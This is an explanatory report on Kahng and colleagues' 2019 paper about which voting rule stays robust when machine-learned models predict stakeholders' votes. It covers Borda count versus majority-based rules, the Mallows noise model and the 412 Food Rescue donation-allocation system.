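# "Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy" (Kahng et al., 2019): which voting rule to use on predicted votes

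## What is virtual democracy, and why does the choice of voting rule matter?

Virtual democracy is a method of automating a group's decisions. A computer learns a model of each member's preferences, predicts how each member would rank the options in a new case, and combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (ICML 2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied which voting rule a designer should use when some of the predictions are wrong.

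Voting is a reasonable way to settle almost any question, but some decisions come up too often for people to vote on each one. At 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organizations such as food pantries, a single dispatcher may have to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, each with several hundred possible recipients. Donors, drivers and pantry managers couldn't rank all those recipients 100 times in a day. Virtual democracy instead uses a model of each person, which can produce the rankings in seconds.

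The procedure runs as follows.

1. Each participant sees pairs of invented options, described by a few features, and picks the better option in each pair.
2. A learning algorithm fits one model to each participant's answers. Because the model works on features, it also covers options that the participant has never seen.
3. When a real case arrives, each model ranks the options actually available.
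4. A voting rule turns the predicted rankings into one collective ranking.

Errors enter at the third step. The true profile consists of the rankings people would have given if asked. The voting rule receives only the noisy profile, which consists of the rankings the models predict.

### Two ways to count the same ballots

Here, a ranking orders all the options from best to worst. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings, and a voting rule turns a profile into one collective ranking.

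Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. With m options, first place earns m − 1 points, second place earns m − 2, and last place earns 0. The rule ranks the options by their total points. An option's average Borda score is its total divided by the number of voters.

Other rules start from head-to-head contests: take two options, and see which of them more than half the voters prefer. Suppose every pair has a winner, and the wins never run in a circle (A beating B, B beating C, C beating A). Then they fit exactly one ranking. A rule is pairwise-majority consistent, or PMC, if it returns that ranking whenever it exists. This is a fairly weak demand, and many well-known rules meet it. They differ in how they handle ties and circles:

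- The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of options, summed over all voters.
- Copeland's method ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win.
- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities one at a time, largest first, and skips any that would close a circle.
- Schulze's method compares two options by the strongest chain of majorities leading from one to the other.

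Three options are enough to set the two approaches against each other. Say 55% of voters rank A first, then B, then C, and the other 45% rank B first, then C, then A. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, and every single voter prefers B to C. There are no ties and no circle, so every PMC rule must return A, B, C. The average Borda scores come out differently:

- B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45
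- A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.10
- C: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

Borda count therefore ranks the options B, A, C. B comes first because no voter ranks it below second place, while 45% rank A last. The head-to-head contests don't reflect how far down a voter's ranking the losing option falls.

Both results are calculated correctly. Since Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951, social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual preferences) has held that no voting rule is perfect, and the choice tends to depend on the setting. Kahng and colleagues propose a criterion specific to virtual democracy and do not argue that either A or B deserves to win. Under this criterion, which they call robustness, a rule should be likely to give the same output on the noisy profile as on the true one. They prove that Borda count is robust for options whose scores are far enough apart, assuming that errors follow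 a standard noise model (the Mallows model), and that PMC rules can fail to be robust even when the true majorities are large.

### Why an earlier system could ignore the question

The framework came from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018. They applied it to a self-driving car that has lost its brakes and must hit someone. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two such accidents, described by features like the number, age and species of the victims. The team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

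A car in that position has no time to run 1.3 million models. So Noothigattu and colleagues merged the learned individual models into one summary model of society before the vote. The summary model gives each outcome a typical utility, with random variation around it, and so assigns a probability to every possible ranking of the outcomes. They then treated each ranking's probability as its share of the ballots, so a ranking with probability 10% counts as the ballot of 10% of voters.

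The choice of rule hardly matters for such an electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never hurts an option when a voter ranks it higher. Borda count, Copeland's method, and plurality, which counts only first places, all qualify. Their proof uses a property they named swap dominance. Option A swap-dominates B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In the summary model, an option with higher typical utility always swap-dominates one with lower typical utility, and no common rule favors the lower one.

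The 55/45 profile fails this condition because neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. For A to swap-dominate B, the ranking A, C, B would have to be at least as common as B, C, A, but no voters hold the first and 45% hold the second. For B to swap-dominate A, the ranking B, A, C would have to be at least as common as A, B, C, but no voters hold the first and 55% hold the second. A summary model can't produce such an electorate, or anything close to it. Merging the models therefore removes the kind of division that leads voting rules to produce different outcomes, with what Kahng and colleagues call a "possibly significant loss to accuracy".

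A food charity has a couple of dozen voters instead of a million, and its dispatcher can wait a few seconds. It can therefore keep a separate model for each person and use it to predict that person's vote. The predicted votes still reflect people's disagreements, so someone has to choose a voting rule to combine them.

### The food-donation system

Kahng and all four coauthors on the ICML paper also worked on the system that prompted it. In *WeBuildAI*, published in November 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe building that system with 412 Food Rescue over about a year. The charity wanted to lighten its dispatchers' load and spread donations more evenly. At the time, 20% of recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations, often because they were the convenient choice. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so short drives favor recipients there, and sending food where the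 need is greatest may mean longer drives for volunteers.

The study began with 23 participants from the four groups that had a say: 3 from the charity's staff, 8 from recipient organizations, 6 volunteer drivers and 6 donors, with a couple who took part together counted as one. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, including all three staff members but only two of the donors. The people who eat the food did not vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so the staff of recipient organizations stood in for them.

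Participants compared pairs of hypothetical recipients on seven features:

- travel time from the donor
- number of clients served
- access to healthy food in the clients' neighborhood
- median income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the last donation
- number of donations in the past three months

They also saw whether the donation was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat.

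The two papers differ on how many comparisons each person made. Kahng and colleagues report roughly 100 per voter. Lee and colleagues report 40 to 50 in the first session, plus another 50 to 100 that 13 participants answered later to retrain their models. If both sets are counted, 100 is about right for those 13 participants and close to the overall average, but about double the number for everyone else.

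Each person's model is a linear random-utility model. A recipient with feature values x has a typical utility of w·x, where w is a list of weights, one per feature, that the algorithm learns for that person. Each time the person compares recipients, the utility they perceive for each one is drawn from a normal distribution around its typical utility, and they choose the recipient with the higher draw. With the usual scaling, the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(w·x − w·y), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when the typical utilities are equal and approaches 100% as x's advantage grows. Utility here means benefit to society in the participant's opinion, not personal gain.

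A linear model can't represent every opinion. Several participants liked mid-size organizations best, for example, but a linear score can only rise or fall with size. The team also tried curved functions, decision trees and neural networks, but with so few answers per person, the linear models predicted best.

Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each feature. Fifteen people had both a learned model and a written rule, and chose between them without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Fourteen of them had also answered 50 new comparisons, and the learned models matched their answers 83% of the time on average, against 78% for the written rules. Accuracy for the learned models ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%. Kahng and colleagues put accuracy in the food system at about 90%, which seems a little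 high given these figures.

One participant, the director of a shelter, kept his written rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case choices. A staff member found that she had stressed poverty and income in her written rule but travel time in her choices between pairs. The ICML analysis assumes that each voter has one true ranking that the model is meant to recover, but for some of these people the ranking seems to have depended on how the researchers asked.

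### Weights, screen and test

All but one of the participants thought some groups should count more than others. Averaging their proposals gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The system splits each group's share evenly among its members, so each of the three employees has about 15% of the votes and each of the eight recipient organizations has 3%.

With these weights, the choice of rule can change the result. Three employees and two recipient organizations together hold 52 of the 100 votes. If those five agreed on a ranking, any PMC rule would return exactly that ranking, whatever the other 18 participants wanted. Under Borda count, the other 48 votes could still change the order.

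Lee and colleagues chose Borda count for its relative simplicity and the robustness result. They explained it to participants, who mostly approved; some liked that every organization receives a score, and some found it democratic. Three said they had trouble thinking of an alternative, so the approval is weak evidence of how Borda count would have fared against another rule. Kahng (2021) concedes in the doctoral thesis *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* that the staff may have liked the well-designed screen more than the rule behind it.

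That screen lists the top twelve recipients for a donation. For each one, it shows the Borda score next to the highest possible score, the average rank that each of the four groups gave it, and, in yellow, any feature on which it is in the top 10% of recipients. Borda count suits this kind of explanation because one can calculate the score from just the group averages and group weights. A human dispatcher makes the final choice, as almost all participants wanted.

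The team ran all 23 models on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = perfectly equal, 100 = one recipient gets all) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the least-served half of organizations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
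| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, probably close to the lowest that opening hours and food types allow. The voting system spread food much more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of it to poor areas, and did so over slightly shorter distances. However, these results come from a simulation that excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the type of food on offer, then assumed the top-ranked remaining recipient would accept. A real dispatcher has to find someone who answers the phone. The simulation also compared the system with human dispatchers, not with the same models under another voting rule, so it is evidence for the whole design but not for Borda count in particular.

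### Did it ever run in live use?

The system was probably not deployed, at least not in the form these papers describe. "Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy" suggests otherwise when it reports that Kahng and colleagues "are using Borda count in our implemented virtual-democracy-based system". The software worked, and the team had built its screen into the charity's database program. But participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and Lee and colleagues named deployment in the field as their next step. Kahng repeated that plan in August 2021. In a spring 2026 lecture, Procaccia (2026, *Social Choice and AI*) still presented only the results on historical data.

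Dispatchers did get a simpler tool, called Suggested Nonprofits, on the software platform that 412 Food Rescue uses. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the tool and traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. The tool removes sites that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. It uses several of the same features as the voting system, but the description mentions no models of individual stakeholders and no vote among them.

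## How does the paper show that Borda count withstands prediction errors?

Kahng and colleagues assume that prediction errors follow the Mallows model, a probability distribution over rankings. They first prove a limit on how often these errors can make Borda count swap two options, then run simulations to measure how often swaps occur.

### The Mallows model

The model measures error by Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, D, B are at distance 2 because they disagree only about B and C and about B and D.

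A Mallows distribution has a central ranking and a noise parameter φ (phi) between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing a particular ranking σ is

Pr(σ) = φ^d / Z

where d is the Kendall tau distance between σ and the central ranking, and Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional misordered pair multiplies the probability by φ. With three options and φ = 0.5, the central ranking has a probability of 38%. The two rankings at distance 1 have 19% each, the two at distance 2 have 9.5% each, and the complete reversal has 4.8%. As φ approaches 0, the central ranking becomes almost certain. At φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely.

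We can also sample from the same distribution by ordering every pair of options independently, each correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ). If the resulting orders contain a cycle, we discard them all and start over until they form a ranking.

Researchers usually apply the model where there is one correct ranking that everyone perceives imperfectly. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) gives the example of experts who rank items by importance, each with a noisy view of the same true order. Disagreement between voters is then noise, and the aim of counting the votes is to recover the true order.

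Kahng and colleagues instead give each voter a separate central ranking, which is that voter's true preferences. They treat the computer's prediction as a random draw around that ranking. Two voters can therefore have opposite views without either being mistaken, and the only noise is the learning algorithm's error.

Kahng et al. argue that the Mallows model suits virtual democracy unusually well, though they concede that it is widely thought to fit its earlier applications poorly. They train and test the learning algorithm on pairwise comparisons, and the Mallows model also depends only on these, since it measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they order differently. This is a reasonable argument for measuring errors in pairs, but it's weaker evidence that real errors follow the Mallows formula. They don't compare the formula with the errors of the food-donation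 models.

### From measured accuracy to φ

Researchers can't observe φ directly, but they can measure β (beta), the share of pairwise comparisons that the models predict correctly. In the paper, β is about 0.9 for the food-donation system. Converting β into φ is hard because accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. A model with a given φ will often reverse a person's first and second choices but rarely the first and the thirtieth.

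The simplest conversion would treat every test pair as neighbors in the voter's true ranking. The model orders neighbors correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), so β = 0.9 would mean φ = 0.11. But then the model would misorder options three places apart only about 0.4% of the time, and options 30 places apart practically never. Kahng and colleagues considered this too optimistic and added a second parameter, κ (kappa). As a simplification, they suppose that each test comparison is between the voter's first choice and the option in position κ. They reason that some value of κ will match the measured accuracy to the right φ, so a result that holds for every κ should carry over to real data.

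Lemma 3 gives the exact relationship:

β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

The proof builds the random ranking by inserting options one at a time in their true order, then adds up the ways option κ can land above the first choice. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) uses an equivalent formula for any two options that far apart, wherever they are in the ranking. So κ describes how far apart the two options in a test pair are, with κ = 2 for neighbors.

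There is no obvious way to rearrange the equation to give φ in terms of β and κ. Lemma 4 supplies an upper limit instead:

φ ≤ ((1 − β)/β)^(1/(2κ−1))

The table shows both results for β = 0.9.

| κ | φ from Lemma 3 | Upper limit from Lemma 4 | Chance of ordering two neighbors correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 54% |
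| 40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 52% |

The same 90% accuracy can therefore come from almost perfect predictions or from ones that barely beat a coin toss on neighboring options. The bound in Lemma 4 is also loose, especially for small κ. It is good enough to prove how the required gap grows, but it makes the final guarantee more conservative than necessary.

Kahng and colleagues do not estimate κ for the food-donation system. One way to get a rough idea is to suppose that the test pairs were like random pairs from the whole list of options. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, quote a formula for the expected number of misordered pairs among m options:

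mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), summed over i from 1 to m

The share of pairs that a given φ puts in the wrong order depends on the number of options. With 40 options there are 780 pairs, and the formula gives 10% of them in the wrong order when φ is about 0.69, which corresponds to κ of about 9. With 300 options, closer to the number a food dispatcher faces, the same 10% requires φ of about 0.94. Boehmer and colleagues warn experimenters that if φ stays fixed while the number of options grows, the share of misordered pairs shrinks toward zero. At φ = 0.7, it is about 10% for 40 options but only 1.5% for 300.

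### Theorem 1

The main positive result concerns two options, x and y, where x has the higher average Borda score on the true profile.

Choose any accuracy β above 1/2 and any ε above 0. Then there is a constant T, depending only on β and ε, such that whenever

- s is at least Tκ log κ, and
- x's average Borda score on the true profile exceeds y's by at least 2s,

x also beats y on the noisy profile with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters.

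The theorem holds for any set of people's true preferences, whether unanimous, evenly split or completely scattered, as long as the two scores are far enough apart.

The chance of a swap shrinks exponentially as voters are added. With ε = 0.5 and 20 voters, it is below one in a million. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires a larger T, and so a wider gap. A β close to 1/2 also requires a larger T.

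The required gap depends on κ but not directly on the number of options, m. Average Borda scores run from 0 to m − 1, so if κ stays fixed as m grows, the required gap becomes a shrinking fraction of that range. The same is true if κ grows, but more slowly than m/log m. Kahng and colleagues write that they were surprised to find the required gap growing almost in proportion to κ.

The guarantee also extends from one pair to the whole ranking. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that Borda count swaps at least one sufficiently separated pair is at most (m(m − 1)/2) · ε^n. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs with smaller gaps, and a real list of recipients will contain many of them.

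### How the proof works

**One option on one ballot.** The first step limits how far prediction error can move an option. Braverman and Mossel build a Mallows ranking by inserting options in their true order. Each new option normally goes to the bottom of the list so far, and the probability that it lands j places higher is at most φ^j. Later insertions can push it down but never up. For an option to finish at least s places too high, it must therefore have jumped at least s places when it went in, and the chance of that is at most

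φ^s + φ^(s+1) + φ^(s+2) + … = φ^s/(1 − φ)

The same limit applies to the chance that an option finishes at least s places too low. At φ = 0.7, the limit is about 9% for 10 places and under 0.3% for 20. One place is worth one point under Borda count, so the limit also applies to errors in the points an option gets from one voter.

**The average over all voters.** Suppose x's average score falls by at least s. Then the ballots on which x loses points must lose at least ns points between them. The proof of Lemma 5 lists every way of dividing ns lost points among some group of voters. Because the model assumes that errors on different ballots are independent, the probabilities multiply, and any one division has a probability of at most φ^(ns)/(1 − φ)^n. Multiplying this by the number of possible divisions gives

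Pr(the average falls by at least s) ≤ [ 2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) × φ^s/(1 − φ) ]^n

where e is about 2.718. The same limit applies to a rise of at least s. Inside the brackets, the first factor grows roughly in proportion to s while φ^s shrinks exponentially. Once s is large enough, the whole bracket is below 1, and raising it to the power n makes it tiny. In ordinary terms, a large error on one ballot is unlikely, and an equally large error in the average would take many such accidents in the same direction.

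Braverman and Mossel had proved a similar limit for an option's average position when all the ballots share one true ranking. Kahng and colleagues could adapt the proof to voters whose true rankings differ because it uses only the distance between an option's predicted and true positions on each ballot.

If x starts 2s ahead of y and ends up level or behind, then either x lost at least s or y gained at least s. The probability that at least one happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Lemma 6 therefore bounds the probability of a swap or a tie by twice the expression in Lemma 5.

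**Replacing φ with β and κ.** Lemma 6 still contains φ, which nobody can measure. To get a swap probability of at most ε^n, it is enough that

sφ^s/(1 − φ) ≤ ε/(16e)

Lemma 4 turns the left side into something measurable. Let c = β/(1 − β), which is 9 when β = 0.9. After some algebra, the left side is at most

c/(c − 1) × s(2κ − 1)/c^(s/(2κ−1))

The power of c in the denominator starts to grow only once s exceeds 2κ − 1, so s must be at least a multiple of κ. The denominator must then outgrow the factors of s and κ in the numerator, which requires s to be larger by a further factor of log κ. Choosing s ≥ Tκ log κ satisfies both requirements, which completes the proof.

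The argument works because moving an option one place always changes its Borda score by the same small amount. Kahng and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that it would also work for other scoring rules that give every position strictly more points than the one below it. Plurality doesn't qualify, since it gives zero points to both second and last place. The theorem therefore supports Borda count as one of probably many robust rules, and Kahng and colleagues concentrated on it partly because it is practical and easy to explain.

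### How large a gap does the proof require?

Theorem 1 doesn't give a value for T, but one can put numbers into Lemma 6. With 100 voters and 40 options, the largest possible gap in average score is 39 points. The limit becomes useful at a gap of about 2.5 points if φ = 0.11, but only at about 33 points if φ = 0.7. A gap that large requires nearly all voters to rank one option near the top and the other near the bottom.

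Both values of φ are consistent with 90% accuracy. In the noisier case, the proof covers almost none of the pairs a designer would worry about in a list of 40. It is more useful for a list of several hundred, where 33 points is a small part of the scale, but φ is probably higher for a list that long. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantees are only asymptotic, and they used simulations for groups of realistic size.

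### The simulations

Each simulated election had 100 voters and 40 options. To create a true profile, Kahng and colleagues drew each voter's ranking from one of two Mallows distributions, one centered on a fixed ranking of the options and the other on its exact reverse. They used the first with probability p and the second otherwise. When p = 1, voters broadly agree. When p = 0.7, there is a majority and an opposed minority, and when p = 0.5, there are two opposed groups of about equal size.

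To simulate prediction error, they then repeatedly drew a noisy ballot for every voter from a Mallows distribution centered on that voter's true ranking, and ran Borda count on the result. For each pair of options, they recorded how often the noisy result reversed the true order. They sorted the pairs into one-point-wide buckets by the true gap in average Borda score and averaged the error rates in each bucket. They repeated this for φ from 0.1 to 0.9.

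The table shows results for p = 1. The middle column comes from the formula for misordered pairs, and the error rates are approximate readings from the paper's charts.

| φ | Share of all pairs predicted correctly | Highest average error rate in any bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 50% |

There were no swaps for φ of 0.3 or below. Above that, error rates were highest for pairs with very small gaps, where even a slight error can change the order. In every setting, the error rate fell quickly as the gap grew. These results are much better than the proof guarantees at φ = 0.7, and they are stronger evidence that Borda count could work in a group of ordinary size.

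The highest error rates are rough figures. A longer version of the paper has charts from a different run, where the peak at φ = 0.4 is about 0.7% instead of 3%. Kahng and colleagues also conclude from that version's additional charts that the chance of a swap depends on the score gap and not on how the true profile was generated. The charts only partly support this, because the peak at φ = 0.4 rises to about 17% for p = 0.7 and 40% for p = 0.5.

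The width of the buckets may explain the difference. When φ is low and voters broadly agree, even neighboring options are typically close to a full point apart. When two equal camps hold opposite views, their votes nearly cancel out and most options finish with similar scores, so the lowest bucket contains many near-ties that are easy to reverse. If this explanation is right, the score gap may still determine the error rate, but a divided electorate will have far fewer pairs with a large gap.

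The simulations also use the same φ to control how much the true rankings vary within each camp and how inaccurate the predictions are, so they can't separate the effects of the two. They add independent Mallows errors to every ballot, as the theorem assumes. The results show how Borda count performs when that assumption is true, but they can't test the assumption itself.

Kahng and colleagues simulated only Borda count, so their charts don't show whether another rule would have made more mistakes. A later study, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022), compares several rules in simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, using a version of the Mallows model. When all the votes came from a distribution around one shared ranking, Borda count and Copeland's method, which is a PMC rule, had the most robust winners at every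 noise level, and plurality had the least robust. That test concerns only the winner, while Kahng and colleagues look at the order of every pair.

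## Why do majority-based rules fail, and can Borda count fail too?

Prediction errors can turn a majority into a minority if the models predict one side of a head-to-head contest more accurately than the other, because the less predictable side loses more votes to error. Kahng and colleagues use this effect to prove their negative result, Theorem 2.

Choose any φ between 0 and 1, any number of options from three upward, and any small probability δ. Then for every large enough number of voters there is a true profile in which

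- the majorities contain no ties or cycles, and every winning margin is at least a fixed share of the electorate, but
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the majorities in the noisy profile also contain no cycles and produce a different ranking.

Every PMC rule must return the majority ranking both times, so its answer changes. There is no cycle in the majority preferences, so it doesn't matter how Kemeny, Copeland's method or ranked pairs would handle one.

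### A 55% majority that loses

In the profile from the start of the report, 55% of voters rank A, B, C and 45% rank B, C, A. This is almost exactly the profile in the proof. Suppose φ = 0.5.

In the larger group, A is just one place above B. The models order neighbors correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), so A stays above B on 66.7% of these ballots. In the smaller group, A is two places below B. Lemma 3, the formula for options a given distance apart, puts the chance of a correct prediction at 76.2%, so A ends up above B on only 23.8% of those ballots. A's expected share of the vote against B is therefore

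0.55 × 0.667 + 0.45 × 0.238 = 0.474

| Contest | True share | Expected share after errors |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 47.4% |
| A over C | 55% | 56.9% |
| B over C | 100% | 66.7% |

The majority ranking of the noisy votes is B, A, C. More voters make this result more certain, because they bring the share of noisy votes that rank A above B closer to its expected 47.4%. With 20 voters, 11 of whom prefer A to B, B beats A about half the time, they tie 19% of the time, and A keeps its lead otherwise. With 1,000 voters, B beats A about 96% of the time.

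Borda count ranks these options B, A, C on the true profile. After errors, the expected average scores are 1.19 for B, 1.04 for A and 0.76 for C, so the ranking stays the same.

The general construction adds more options. The majority ranks A first, B second and the rest in a fixed order, while the minority uses the same order but moves A to the bottom. The other options keep their order in the noisy majorities because all voters agree on it. Kahng and colleagues show that A's expected share of the vote against an opponent rises as that opponent gets lower in the order. For large electorates, this rules out a cycle in which A beats one option but loses to a lower one. A therefore has a single place in the order, below B.

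Errors can overturn a large majority that prefers A to B. If the minority ranks A so far below B that the models almost never reverse the pair, A's expected share of the predicted votes is the majority's size divided by 1 + φ, so A loses whenever the majority is smaller than (1 + φ)/2. That threshold is 75% for φ = 0.5 and 85% for φ = 0.7, even though at φ = 0.7 the models still get about 90% of all pairs right in a list of 40.

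Theorem 2 covers every noise level φ, but its proof uses a different profile for each one, and the margin that Kahng and colleagues call significant can be narrow when noise is low. With φ = 0.1 and three options, the majority in the proof is only about 52%.

### A flip under Borda count

Kahng and colleagues don't give an example of Borda count failing, but Lemma 3 is enough to construct one. Let φ = 0.2, and suppose 51% of voters rank Y, X, A, B while 49% rank A, X, Y, B. With four options, Lemma 3 gives these expected points for each true position:

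| True position | True points | Expected points after errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 2.756 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.941 |
| 3rd | 1 | 1.059 |
| 4th | 0 | 0.244 |

Y's true average score is 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 1 = 2.02, and X's is 2.00 because X is second on every ballot. With errors, Y's expected score falls to 0.51 × 2.756 + 0.49 × 1.059 = 1.925 and X's falls to 1.941, so Borda count puts X first instead of Y.

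A PMC rule ranks this profile correctly. Y beats X by 51 to 49 on the true ballots, and Y's expected share after errors is 50.7%. The other majorities also remain. The margins are so small that it takes many voters to see the difference between the rules. With 25,000 voters, Borda count's ranking would flip and a PMC rule would keep the true ranking, each with a probability of about 99%.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which covers only pairs with a large enough gap in average score. Here the gap is 0.02 points. The example shows that the theorem needs a condition like this, however many voters there are.

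Errors can only lower an option at the top of a ballot and only raise one at the bottom, so they pull scores toward the middle, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the pull. Under Borda count, however, the pull changes an option's expected score on a ballot by at most φ/(1 − φ) points, however long the list is. In a very large electorate, errors therefore won't swap two options whose average scores differ by more than 2φ/(1 − φ) points, which is 0.5 points for φ = 0.2 and 4.7 points for φ = 0.7. A small group needs a larger gap to allow for chance. The paper's own bound requires a much larger gap than 4.7 points at φ = 0.7, about 33 points in a list of 40.

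PMC rules are also reliable if every majority is larger than (1 + φ)/2, because a large noisy profile will then almost certainly give the same majority ranking as the true one. So the two kinds of rule differ partly in degree. At φ = 0.7, Borda count needs a gap of 4.7 points out of a possible 39, while a PMC rule may need 85% of voters to agree on every pair. Only Borda count's condition gets easier to meet as the list grows.

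Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are "not directly comparable", since a Borda gap and a majority margin measure different things. They still conclude that Borda scores are inherently more robust. The safe zones support this conclusion for long lists, but Theorem 2 alone doesn't, because it shows only that bad profiles exist for PMC rules, and they also exist for Borda count.

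### How often do the rules differ?

A designer can't predict from constructed profiles how a rule will behave on ordinary ones. Copeland's method matched Borda count in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, but the simulated voters in that comparison clustered around a single ranking, unlike the split electorate in Theorem 2.

Heilman's *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) tested electorates with no shared order, where every voter's ranking was random. Each ballot then had a fixed chance of being replaced by a new random ranking. The table shows how often this changed the winner among three candidates.

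| Rule | 1% chance of replacement | 10% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Copeland's method | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Borda count does better than the three PMC rules, but its lead over Kemeny is tiny. The figures for ranked pairs are odd, because with three candidates and no ties, Kemeny and ranked pairs always choose the same winner. Both resolve a cycle by discarding its narrowest majority. The gap between them probably comes from the handling of ties or another detail of the simulation, so the smaller differences in the table don't mean much. The errors are replacement errors, which can reverse a ballot as easily as swap two neighboring candidates. The results concern only the winner.

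### Does the food system meet the assumptions?

Theorem 1 assumes that the models are equally accurate for everyone, that their errors are independent, and that all votes count equally. The food-donation system violates all three.

**Equal accuracy.** The learned models' accuracies ranged from 56% to 94%. Even on the most favorable reading, where every test pair had been neighbors, φ would range from about 0.06 for the most predictable person to 0.79 for the least. The proof still works if φ is set to the highest value in the group, because all its bounds loosen as φ rises, but then one badly predicted person determines the gap required for everyone.

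Uneven accuracy can also change results directly. With only two options, Borda count and majority rule are the same. Suppose 55% of voters prefer A, and the models predict their votes with 60% accuracy. The other 45% prefer B, and the models predict their votes with 90% accuracy. A's expected share is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 37.5%, so B wins easily. If accuracy were above 50% and equal for both groups, A would win a large vote.

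People effectively lose influence when the models predict their votes badly. This could matter in practice. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the learned models averaged 92% accuracy for the two staff members tested and 77% for the five volunteers. The samples are very small, and some participants later chose their written rule over the learned model. Still, the staff already had the most votes, and more accurate models would increase their advantage.

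The proof of Theorem 1 works only if people's errors are independent, meaning that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Flanigan and colleagues call independence across rankings the critical assumption in their own, closely related analysis.

The food models all used the same features. Lee and colleagues chose the factors that participants mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out the type of organization and its address, in case these led people to make biased guesses about the race, gender or age of its clients. The final features also omitted how fast an organization can hand out food, which participants had mentioned. If most voters care about speed, most models will overrate a slow pantry.

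With φ = 0.7 and 20 independent voters, the paper's limit on the chance that an option's average position drops by 20 places is below one in a billion. If the models of all 20 voters made exactly the same error, the limit would be about 0.27%, the same as for a single ballot, and adding voters wouldn't lower it.

A missing feature may be worse than that, because it causes an error that repeats across donations instead of varying at random. The slow pantry is always slow, so the system would overrate it every week. Any voting rule that relies on the predicted ballots has this problem, so the problem doesn't favor PMC rules. But the exponential guarantee in Theorem 1 no longer applies, and a designer would do better to look for missing features than to recruit more voters.

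The system applies its group weights by copying ballots, so each employee's ballot counts about 15 times. The copies contain the same errors, so the 100 votes are not independent. A standard way to account for unequal weights is to express each person's weight as a share of the total vote, then divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares. By this measure, the 23 participants average out random errors about as well as 12 people with equal votes.

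This substantially affects the guarantee. The charity's database had 380 eligible recipients, which form 72,010 pairs. With ε = 0.5, the chance of swapping at least one well-separated pair is at most 0.9% for 23 equal voters. For 12 equal voters, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, so there is no guarantee. A smaller ε would restore it, but only for pairs with a wider gap. The paper's simulations don't test this situation, since they used 100 equally weighted voters.

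Theorem 2 also requires a large electorate. In the 20-voter version of the A, B, C example, the predicted votes often produced the same majority ranking as the true votes. In a group that small, chance affects the result about as much as the systematic effect of prediction errors.

### A robust rule need not be a good one

The robustness test compares each rule only with itself, so a rule that always listed the options alphabetically or always favored the charity's oldest partner would pass perfectly. A reversed Borda count, in which the lowest score wins, would be exactly as robust as the normal one.

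Heilman notes similar cases. With two candidates, electing the loser of the majority vote is as stable as electing the winner. Letting one voter decide is more stable than either, unless the analysis excludes rules that give any one voter a large influence. In the three-candidate test above, with a 10% chance of replacement, that voter's first choice would change 6.7% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the Borda winner.

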